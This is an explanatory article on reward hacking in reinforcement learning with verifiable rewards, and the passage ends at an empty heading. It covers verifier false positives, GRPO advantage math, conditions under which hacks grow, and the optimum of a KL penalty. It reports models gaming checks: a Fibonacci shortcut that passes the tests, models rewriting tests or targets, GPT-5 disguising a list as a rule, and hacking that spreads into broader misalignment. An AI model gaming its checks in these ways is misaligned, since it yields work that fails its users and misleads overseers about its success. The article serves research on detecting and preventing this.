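# KL Regularisation, Reward Shaping and Human Review as Remedies for Reward Hacking

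## How a model is trained against a verifier, and what the verifier can miss

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by scoring each response with an automatic check, called the verifier, and making the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Developers use it mostly for mathematics and code, where checks take few resources and need no human labeller. Its weakness is that the model learns to pass the check, which can differ from doing the intended task. In reward hacking, the score rises during training while success at the intended task falls.

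The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLVR as the newest of three kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on text. Instruction tuning teaches the format of a useful answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then fits the model to what people prefer, using a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons to score responses. RLVR mostly replaces the reward model with a check that gives a definite verdict. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 were the first models to use RLVR with great success, and the rest of the industry soon adopted it.

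### The training loop

The model in training is the policy, written π. Given a prompt *x*, it assigns a probability to every possible response *y*. The verifier gives each response a reward R(*x*, *y*), usually 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The goal of training is to raise the average reward J = E[R(*x*, *y*)], which, with rewards of 1 or 0, is the probability that the verifier accepts a response. Lambert summarises the procedure as a cycle of sampling several answers to each question, adjusting the model's parameters to make the rewarded answers more likely, and repeating with the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times.

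Lambert's illustration of a coding task asks for a function fib(n) that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and tests it at three points: fib(0) must be 0, fib(1) must be 1 and fib(10) must be 55. A proper solution passes. So does this:

```
def fib(n):
    return n if n < 2 else 55
```

This program returns 55 for every n above 1, so among those inputs it is right only at n = 10, but it still earns a reward of 1. This matters even if the model has no intention to cheat. If such a program is sampled even occasionally, the update that follows will make it more likely to be sampled again.

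How hard the update pushes depends on the advantage, a measure of how much better a response did than the policy usually does on that prompt. A positive advantage raises the probability of the response's tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time) and a negative one lowers it. Two algorithms dominate, and they estimate the advantage differently. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a critic, usually another copy of the model, to predict at each token the reward still to come, and derives the advantage from the gap between prediction and outcome. PPO also clips the update: once a token's probability has moved by more than a set ratio in the favoured direction, the push stops. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping and drops the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each with the rest:

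Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four samples for the Fibonacci task include one proper solution, the shortcut above and two programs that crash. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training therefore reinforces the shortcut as strongly as the proper solution. If the shortcut is the only accepted program in a group of eight, its advantage rises to about 2.6, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to a rare success. Lambert mentions this weighting as a possible benefit, since a lone correct answer to a hard question is a valuable signal, but the formula gives the same weight to a lone accepted answer that is wrong.

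### From tight verifiers to loose ones

Lambert writes that most maths and code set-ups go without a reward model because models are robust to over-optimisation in these domains. Recent audits of verifiers suggest that this is too optimistic. A verifier gives a false positive when it accepts a response that fails the intended task, and a false negative when it rejects one that succeeds. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, found that their direction depends more on what a verifier tests and who built it than on its type. Any ranking of verifiers by type is therefore rough, and a carelessly written test suite can accept more failed responses than a carefully designed judge, though some types still leave much less unexamined than others.

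Formal proof checkers are the strictest verifiers. In Lean, the best known, a proof is a piece of code, and a small trusted core called the kernel checks every step. The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks over 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems with some overlap, and found 4,833 suspected defects, of which 398 could be certified by machine. Some statements had contradictory hypotheses, from which anything follows. Others changed meaning through quirks of the language, such as the rule that 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers. The software around the kernel can also fail. A bug in older versions let a proof-search command report success without a proper kernel check, and at least three proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model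 for theorem proving, relied on it. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an audit of the Lean archive for the Riemann hypothesis, explains that if the checking software is sound, acceptance shows that the statement follows from its axioms, but not that it is the intended statement.

Exact answer matching, the usual check in mathematics, extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored one. Its errors are mainly false negatives. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular matchers and found that more than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but that they rejected about 14% of correct answers, and more as the model producing the answers got stronger. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) gave four matchers rewritten answers that were equivalent to the stored one by construction, and acceptance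 ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Adding a full stop at the end was sometimes enough to cause a rejection. One matcher also produced false positives. It tolerated a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted an answer that was off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Matching also doesn't check the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a derivation, which is an error only if the designer wanted the derivation.

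Unit tests check a program only on chosen inputs. The Fibonacci shortcut is a toy example, but tests for professional code can have the same gap. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects, scores patches with the projects' own tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for the benchmark and re-ran 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones, of which 19.78% failed. In one case, the patch had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test only tried passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion had passed.

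Better tests would catch that, but not everything a project cares about. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human patches that their projects had accepted. They rejected some patches for style and others because they broke other code or did not fix the problem. (The AI agents had one attempt and no feedback, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about what the agents could do.) Tests can also be too strict. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI noted that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, so those tests can reject a different but valid solution.

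Rule checks for instruction following are looser still. They are small programs that count words or look for a required phrase, and they don't check whether the response is any good. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced a benchmark of such rules, acknowledges that many of the constraints real users set have no easily verifiable ground truth. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) scored constraint satisfaction and response quality separately. In each of three matched pairs of checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3, the checkpoint with RLVR satisfied more constraints than the one without it but answered the underlying request less well.

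An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade responses. Given the correct answer, it can recognise that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same, which a rule-based matcher may miss, but it is easier to fool. In one comparison reported by Gupta and Joshi on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a judge accepted 33.6% of incorrect responses and a rule-based matcher accepted none. Even a single symbol or an empty opener such as "let me think" was accepted 80.6% of the time on average by Llama-3-70B and 14.6% by GPT-4o, both 2024 models. Huang and colleagues found that blank characters and garbled text fooled judges that write out their reasoning, while judges that output only a verdict were much harder to fool. A judge can in principle examine anything in a response, but it isn't certain to examine any particular part.

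Medical advice and essays have no single correct answer to compare with, so a judge can score them against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. The judge can misapply a criterion, and anything missing from the rubric goes unscored. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria on medical questions and 19.8% on science questions. Even with a strong judge in its place, judges working without the rubric preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts, because the rubric had left out something that affected their preferences.

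Reward models are usually the loosest verifiers. In Lambert's example, a request to explain opportunity cost, scoring means weighing clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness at once. The score estimates what human raters would have preferred, so it misses whatever the raters could not see for themselves, and it is unreliable for kinds of response that were rare in the comparisons used for training. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, is an exception. In one test it accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses, though it also rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

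### Accepted errors, the hacked share and reward hacking

An accepted error, or hack, is a response that the verifier accepts although it fails the intended task. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) track hacks using the acceptance probability *p* and the hacked share *q*, the fraction of accepted responses that are hacks. If there are no false negatives, the policy succeeds at the task with probability *p*(1 − *q*) and produces a hack with probability *pq*. The average reward is *p*, so it does not show what share of accepted responses are hacks.

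The hacked share depends on how often the policy succeeds as well as on the verifier's false-positive rate, which is the fraction of *failing* responses that it accepts. Suppose a verifier has a false-positive rate of 5% and no false negatives. On an easy prompt where the policy succeeds 80% of the time, 1,000 samples give 800 correct responses and 10 hacks, a hacked share of about 1%. On a hard prompt where the policy succeeds 5% of the time, the same verifier accepts 50 correct responses and about 48 hacks, so nearly half of the responses that training reinforces are wrong.

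Reward hacking occurs when training increases a model's proxy reward, which is the reward used in place of success at the intended task, without making the model better at that task. The idea is older than language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent whose proxy reward was its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over targets as they reappeared, and it scored 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race.

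Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy is hackable with respect to the true reward if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy reward can be hacked if one policy beats another on the proxy but loses to it on the true reward. In the paper's example, the owner of a cleaning robot values the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen equally but rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then beats cleaning the other two rooms by 1 to 0 on the proxy, but loses by 1 to 2 on what the owner wants. If the owner rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms beats another on the proxy while losing to it on the true reward, so leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless.

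Skalse and colleagues proved that, when all randomised policies are considered, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this definition is far too restrictive, which seems right if its purpose is to separate good proxies from bad ones, since nearly every proxy fails. The paper also argues that a fall in true reward is not enough to show reward hacking, because training on the exact opposite of the true reward would lower it too, and nobody would consider that a reasonable proxy.

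For RLVR, it is more useful to ask whether a given training run actually raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Moya and colleagues define reward hacking this way, with acceptance *p* as the proxy and correctness *p*(1 − *q*) as the true reward, where *q* is the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 80% while the hacked share rises from 10% to 20%. Correctness then rises from 45% to 64%, so this is not reward hacking, even though there are more hacks than before. If the hacked share had risen to 50% instead, the reward curve would be the same but correctness would have fallen to 40%, which is reward hacking.

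### Three remedies

The remedies act on different parts of this process. A KL penalty penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. This limits how far the policy moves towards both good and bad responses. Reward shaping transforms the reward or adds terms to it before the policy trains on it, which changes what the policy is rewarded for. In human review, people audit some of the accepted responses to check whether each one succeeds at the intended task, which adds information about correctness.

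## How verifier errors grow into reward hacking

On the hard prompt described earlier, a verifier that accepts 5% of failing responses accepted 50 correct responses and about 48 hacks. These errors don't necessarily lead to reward hacking. The harm they do depends heavily on whether the policy can learn to cause them. The policy produced 950 failing responses, and training made the roughly 902 that the verifier rejected less likely. If the 48 hacks were a random draw from the 950, no particular kind of failing response did well, so the policy has no pattern to learn. But if all 48 were of one kind that the verifier always accepts, the policy can learn to produce that kind every time. The false-positive rate is 5% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

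### Random errors

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and on nothing else about the prompt or the response. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how GRPO behaves under such errors. Their result turns on Youden's index, written Y here because J already stands for the average reward:

Y = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

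The true-positive rate is the fraction of correct responses that the verifier accepts. The index is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for a coin toss, and negative for a verifier that accepts failing responses at a higher rate than correct ones. The verifier in the example above has an index of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

Let *b* be the probability that the policy gives a failing response. A correct response earns the true-positive rate on average and a failing one earns the false-positive rate, so the gap between their average rewards is Y. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which makes the gap in advantage Y/σ. For a policy that chooses between one correct and one failing kind of response, this gives

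d*b*/d*t* = −η · (Y/σ) · [*b*(1 − *b*)]²

where η is the learning rate. One factor of *b*(1 − *b*) appears because both kinds of response must turn up in the samples before training can compare them. The other appears because probabilities near 0 or 1 are slow to move. Everything except Y is positive, so the sign of Y decides the direction. If it is positive, failing responses die out, and noise only affects how long this takes. At an index of 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps.

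To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of validation problems before training.

| Youden's index | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
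| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results match the theory in direction. The theory also predicts that noisy training eventually catches up, but this is unconfirmed because the runs stopped after two passes through the data, with the noisier ones still behind. The equation also accounts for the difference between the two runs at 0.3. On a prompt that the model solves 12.8% of the time, σ is 0.19 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.44 if they are all false positives, so the initial push towards correct responses is more than twice as strong with false negatives as with false positives.

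Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that some verifier noise reduced performance very little. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and sometimes inverted every test result for a group of responses to the same prompt. At the noise rates they tested up to 20%, the model scored within one percentage point of the 89.0% it reached with clean tests. At 30% it scored two points lower, and at 40% performance dropped substantially. The validation set has only 90 problems, however, and the 95% interval for the change at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

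Inverting all the rewards in a group is an unusually mild form of noise. It turns each advantage Aᵢ into −Aᵢ, so at a noise rate of ε the average advantage is (1 − ε)Aᵢ − εAᵢ = (1 − 2ε)Aᵢ, which has the same sign as Aᵢ whenever ε is below one half. Errors that affect only some responses in a group distort the comparison between them. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the results of individual responses at a rate of 10%, the final score was 86.3%, compared with 88.4% with clean tests. Inverting individual test results lowered it to 85.2%.

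They also resampled the noise each time a prompt appeared, so the policy could never learn which wrong programs would pass, whereas real verifiers repeat their mistakes. In another run, an LLM judge with 4 billion parameters replaced the tests and predicted their results. The judge's scores rose during training, while the score on the real tests peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%. A judge with 30 billion parameters did much better, ending at 86.9%. This is weak evidence of hacking, because there was only one run per judge, and the judges scored training problems while the real tests scored validation problems. But it does suggest that results on random noise are a poor guide to what a judge will do.

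### Systematic errors

A systematic error depends on the content of the prompt or response, so the policy can learn to trigger or avoid it, and the error rate can change during training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added one such error at a time to a perfect verifier for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Their two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, started at about 20% accuracy and reached 90% with the perfect verifier.

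Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, the models stopped using the format and then learned the arithmetic. The models even got around a verifier that rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that fooled the language detector.

False positives did lasting damage. One flawed verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one. With a tolerance of 10%, for instance, it would accept 75 when the right answer was 79.637. The false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every response then earned the same reward, so the models had little left to learn from. Accuracy levelled off below what clean training achieved, but it didn't fall, because getting close to the answer doesn't rule out getting it right.

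Another verifier accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened with it and then reasoned mostly correctly, and accuracy again levelled off. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to almost zero because the models had learned to write Python-like code that was never run, followed by an invented output. Rewarding the word had also reinforced the way of answering that came with it.

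Egashira and colleagues measured this association by averaging the advantages that a perfect verifier would have given to responses containing a trigger. A negative average means that the trigger tends to come with wrong answers. When they repeated the experiment with many three-token triggers, common triggers with a negative average led to collapse, while common ones with a positive average led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative average tended to disappear during training before they could do harm.

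The initial error rate did not reliably predict any of these outcomes. When the researchers removed one side of the tolerance interval, so that only answers on the other side of the correct value passed, the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers, yet training went worse, especially for OLMo. They think the one-sided interval pushed the models to over- or underestimate systematically. Using the perfect verifier on one step in ten mostly repaired a plateau but only slowed the collapse, which stopped when the perfect verifier was used on every second step.

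### The condition for growth

These experiments show that hacks can spread, but not what determines whether they do. Moya and colleagues derived a condition for hacks to spread. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and a policy that follows the exact gradient of the average reward in very small steps.

Every response is then correct (G), a hack (H) or rejected (N), with probabilities p_G, p_H and p_N. With *p* = p_G + p_H and *q* = p_H/*p* as before, correctness changes at the rate

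dp_G/d*t* = (1 − *q*) · d*p*/d*t* − *p* · d*q*/d*t*

The first term is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more responses. The second is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards hacks. Reward hacking begins when the loss exceeds the gain. Because acceptance never falls under exact gradient ascent, this can happen only while hacks make up a growing share of accepted responses.

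It is easier to follow the log odds of a hack against a correct response, *z* = log(p_H/p_G), which rise exactly when *q* rises. For each group, let *s* be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction in parameter space that raises that probability fastest. Training moves the parameters along *g*, the gradient of *p*, so

d*z*/d*t* = (s_H − s_G) · *g*

The next step is to express *g* through the three groups. Since *p* = p_G + p_H, the gradient is *g* = *p*[(1 − *q*)s_G + *q*s_H]. Since *p* is also 1 − p_N, it equals −(1 − *p*)s_N as well. Solving the first equation for the bracket and the second for s_N, then subtracting, gives

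(1 − *q*)s_G + *q*s_H − s_N = *g*/*p* + *g*/(1 − *p*) = *g*/[*p*(1 − *p*)]

Rearranging the left-hand side yields *g* = *p*(1 − *p*)[(s_G − s_N) + *q*(s_H − s_G)], and substituting this into the equation for *z* gives the result:

d*z*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*) · [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + *q*‖s_H − s_G‖²]

The hacked share grows if and only if the expression in square brackets is positive. The first term, the correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when the change that turns rejected responses into correct ones also favours hacks over correct responses. The second term, the hack bias, is never negative and grows with the hacks' share of accepted responses, because hacks contribute to the gradient in proportion to that share.

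In a simple case, the policy has only three possible responses, one of each type, and a separate adjustable parameter for each. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is 2*q*, so the more likely of the two accepted responses gains on the other, and the hacked share grows only if it is already above one half.

A language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so the leakage can take other values. Suppose a model's rejected programs crash because they are too complicated, its correct programs are simpler, and its hacks, like the Fibonacci shortcut, are simpler still. An update that teaches the model to write simpler programs moves it from crashes towards correct solutions, but also from correct solutions towards shortcuts. The leakage is then positive, and hacks can become more common even if they start out rare. If correct programs are instead the most complicated of the three,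 the leakage is negative and can outweigh the bias.

Moya and colleagues tested the theory on contextual bandits, simple decision problems in which a policy sees a context, picks one response and receives a reward. They used three starting points:

- From a hacked share of 0.1, acceptance and correctness both rose.
- From 0.3, correctness rose at first and then fell, while acceptance kept rising.
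- From 0.5, correctness fell throughout the recorded period.

The run from 0.3 is the most worrying for anyone who plans to check a model only early in training. The condition describes a single moment, and both the scores and the hacked share change as the policy changes.

The researchers also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying it was a hack. They first fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct responses and hacks, then trained it with GRPO. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The set-up makes hacking very easy, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary training.

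### Mistakes shared across prompts

A model uses the same parameters on every prompt, so what it learns on one prompt affects its responses to others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated this effect in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a setting small enough to compute every probability exactly. The 64 prompts were multiplication problems with two numbers from 2 to 9, the possible responses were the 100 two-digit strings, and the policy was a transformer with about 100,000 parameters. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer, so its false-positive rate was always 1 in 99. They varied how many prompts shared the same accepted wrong answer.

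After supervised training, which included some demonstrations of the accepted wrong answers, the model started reinforcement learning with 44% accuracy and an average hacked share of 12.8%. When the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each prompt, reinforcement learning cut the hacked share to 2.5% and raised accuracy to 97.4%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 prompts, the hacked share ended at 16.0% and accuracy at 84.0%. The ten runs behind that 16.0% average varied widely. One ended at 56%, and the median run finished slightly below its starting level. At this learning rate, training suppressed the isolated errors but did not reliably amplify the shared one.

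Some arithmetic explains why the number of prompts matters. Suppose the verifier accepts a fraction V of all the policy's responses. Relative to that average, an accepted response has an advantage of 1 − V and a rejected one has an advantage of −V. If a fraction *u* of prompts accept a particular wrong answer, and the policy is equally likely to give it on all of them, the combined push on that answer is proportional to

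*u*(1 − V) − (1 − *u*)V = *u* − V

A wrong answer that passes on 60% of prompts becomes more common while the acceptance rate is below 60% and less common once the rate exceeds it. A wrong answer that passes on only one prompt is discouraged by rejections on the other 63. The policy gives a wrong answer more often on some prompts than on others, and those prompts count for more. If the model makes a mistake mostly on prompts where the verifier accepts it, few rejections will discourage that mistake. Li and colleagues stress that this calculation covers only part of the interaction between prompts and does not predict exactly where growth begins.

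A control experiment supports the explanation. The researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the network, so that training on one could not affect another, and the relationship between error sharing and hacking disappeared. A separate experiment varied both the false-positive rate and the number of prompts sharing an error. The number of prompts sharing an error explained 43% of the variation in the log odds of hacking, compared with 12% for the false-positive rate.

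Whether hacking rises or falls overall also depends on the size of the training steps. At three times the learning rate, the universal wrong answer gained 60 percentage points of hacked share, while the isolated ones still shrank. At even higher rates, the isolated ones grew too. Under GRPO with groups of eight sampled responses, the change ranged from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 66, and wrong answers began to gain once the verifier accepted them on about 27% of prompts. More sharing led to more hacking at every learning rate at which training converged, so this finding is more robust than the overall direction of change. However, it comes from a tiny model with planted errors, and Li and colleagues have not tested it on a large one.

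### Does training inherit hacks or amplify them?

Li and colleagues designed their experiment to address a dispute over whether reinforcement learning makes hacking more common or the trained model simply repeats hacks that the original model already produced. The difference matters because reward hacking requires the hacked share to grow. Some theory supports the second view, since at the exact optimum of training with a KL penalty, the hacked share on each prompt is the same as in the reference policy.

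The best evidence that models inherit verifier errors rather than amplify them comes from ordinary flawed tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared training on leaky and hardened test suites for code, using preregistered predictions, and found no amplification in any of three model families. The share of false positives drifted down in one family and stayed flat in the other two, even after a continuation doubled the length of training. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that false positives should die out under such tests, so the flat results support only part of it. Nearly half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks, which the aggregate results did not show.

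*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for both accounts. Its test environment gives models a number puzzle in two files, one for the solution and one containing the test. The model is meant to combine the given numbers to reach a target, but it can also change the target or rewrite the test so that anything passes. Training rewarded passing the test, while a hidden check recorded whether the model had solved the original puzzle. Of eight models trained this way, two learned to hack and the rest got better at the puzzles.

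The researchers also fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, a common way to filter such data, but about 1.2% of those were hacks. At first, the fine-tuned models almost never hacked. Most learned to during reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96% of the time in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B barely hacked, and it is unclear why. The examples also influenced how models hacked. The 7B model rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done, while a 3B model that had learned to hack without examples changed the target number.

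A hack can therefore be both inherited and amplified. Training can't reinforce a hack that the policy never samples, which may be why most of the models didn't hack without the examples. Once a hack appears occasionally, training can make it dominant. Li and colleagues suggest that this happened in Countdown-Code and not in Zhang's experiment because of how widely the exploits were shared across tasks. Rewriting the test works on every puzzle, whereas a gap in a test suite usually helps on only one task. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has measured how widely the model's mistakes pass in either setting.

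*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) compares two verifiers for the same task. Its puzzles describe some trains and state which ones go east. The model must find a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". The usual verifier applies the rule to the given trains and checks the directions, so a response can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. OpenAI's GPT-5 models and OLMo 3, all trained with RLVR, sometimes did this, while the models without RLVR never did. GPT-5 disguised one such list as a rule by naming the individual cars of the eastbound trains.

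The models in that comparison differ in many other ways, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of the same base model, one against the usual verifier and the other against an isomorphic check. This check renames all the trains and cars but leaves their properties alone, so a real rule still works but a list of names fails. In the copy trained with the usual verifier, a gap between its scores on the two checks opened partway through training and kept widening. In the other copy, the gap stayed near zero. The verifier therefore caused the hacking, at least on this kind of puzzle. The fix required no human review, but someone had to know which changes to a puzzle should not affect whether an answer is correct.

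Harder puzzles and longer reasoning both made the shortcut more common. Across all models, Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts in the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 in the harder half. GPT-5-mini used none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. If this holds elsewhere, a verifier that seems safe on easy tasks or with a weaker model may not be safe on harder tasks or with a stronger model.

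The effects of hacking can also spread beyond the training task. Khalifa and colleagues found that hacking learned on their puzzles carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), cited by Li and colleagues, reported that hacking in production training generalised into broader misalignment. A developer who looks only at accuracy on the training task could miss these effects.

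### Probing a verifier before training

Choosing a verifier by its accuracy on a fixed set of responses can select the wrong one. Huang and colleagues found that model-based verifiers for mathematics were more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed dataset, yet were easier to hack and led to worse results after training. A fixed dataset contains responses from before training, and training moves the policy towards responses that the verifier wrongly accepts.

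One alternative is to look for those responses directly by fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many unusual inputs to see what breaks. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to targets that include code verifiers that run only the visible tests or treat printed output as proof that a program works. Fuzzing can expose programming errors before a model learns to exploit them, though a particular model might not find the same bugs.

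Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tried to predict the outcome of training itself. Their task was to explain why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request, by citing the features of the request that mattered. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features decided each case. The true score rewards a model for citing the relevant features and leaving out the rest. The researchers then built seven kinds of flawed verifier and wrote sample explanations of known quality to test them on. For each verifier they measured two things:

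- The selection error is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half.
- The signed gap is the average difference between the verifier's score and the true score. A verifier with a positive gap is optimistic.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier. Training on the exact reward raised the model's true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs. One optimistic verifier, with a selection error of 0.208, checked whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model trained against it learned to cite nearly everything, and in one run its true score fell to 0.667 while the verifier's score was 0.940.

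A verifier that checked only for the words "allow" or "block" had a selection error of 0.504, no better than a coin toss. Training stagnated because the model already got the decision right almost every time, so all the responses in a group earned the same reward and the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps. Random errors in reading the citations lowered the final score without producing a hack. Verifiers that scored responses wrongly but mostly ranked them correctly did little or no harm, as one would expect with an algorithm that learns by comparing responses.

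The probe also correctly predicted that training with an LLM judge would not lead to hacking. The researchers had informally expected hacking because the judge overrated the model's early responses. On the sample explanations, however, the judge's scores were slightly too low and its selection error was only 0.090. In a single run, the model trained with this judge scored 0.865, about the same as with the exact reward.

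Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, two models and several other changes. The verifier that ignored irrelevant citations did harm in all ten new runs, and the harm was clear in seven. For a given amount of misranking, optimistic verifiers again did more damage than pessimistic ones. The damage was smaller than in the original experiment, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218, and none of the explanations the team tested accounted for the difference. The probe is therefore better at predicting the kind of failure than its severity.

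This is more encouraging than Egashira and colleagues' finding that initial error rates can't predict the outcome. The difference is probably because the sample deliberately included padded explanations. A set drawn from the untrained model might have contained too few of them to reveal the weakness. The method therefore depends on someone thinking of padding before the model learns to do it. It also requires knowing the true quality of every sample. A program could compute this for access rules, but most tasks with loose verifiers would need human judgement.

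## What a KL penalty does to the policy

A KL penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. For a given prompt,

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*))], with *y* sampled from π

The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. For example, if a policy always gives the same response, and the reference gives that response 5% of the time, the divergence is log 20, or about 3 nats. The order of the two policies matters, because KL(π_ref‖π) averages over responses from the reference instead and usually has a different value.

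Training with the penalty aims to maximise

J_β(π) = E[R(*y*)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

The penalty subtracts β units of reward for each nat. At β = 0.5, the penalty for the move in the example is 1.5, which is more than any gain from a verifier whose rewards are 0 and 1. At β = 0.05, it is only 0.15.

### The optimum

It is possible to work out exactly which policy maximises this objective. Since R(*y*) = β log e^(R(*y*)/β), both terms fit into one expectation:

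J_β(π) = −β · E[log(π(*y*) / (π_ref(*y*) e^(R(*y*)/β)))]

The expression π_ref(*y*) e^(R(*y*)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because its values don't sum to 1. Let Z be their sum over all responses, and define

π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) e^(R(*y*)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the objective gives

J_β(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π\*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero. The optimum is therefore π\*, obtained by multiplying the reference probability of each response by e^(R/β) and rescaling so the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this short proof.

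Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, the factor e^(R/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. With a 0/1 verifier and β = 0.5, acceptance multiplies a response's odds relative to a rejected one by e², or about 7.4. A larger β weakens the evidence, so a strong penalty means a modest update (*Conditioning Predictive Models*, 2023).

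Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why developers need the penalty even when the reward is perfect. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response and loses the variety of the reference model. With a 0/1 verifier, all accepted responses tie, so the unpenalised objective has no single best policy. Even a tiny penalty breaks the tie, and as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the distribution you would get by sampling from the reference model and discarding every rejected response.

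The Bayesian interpretation also distinguishes between a target policy π\* that is itself bad and training that fails to reach it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this interpretation offers little help in choosing β.

### Penalising the reward or the loss

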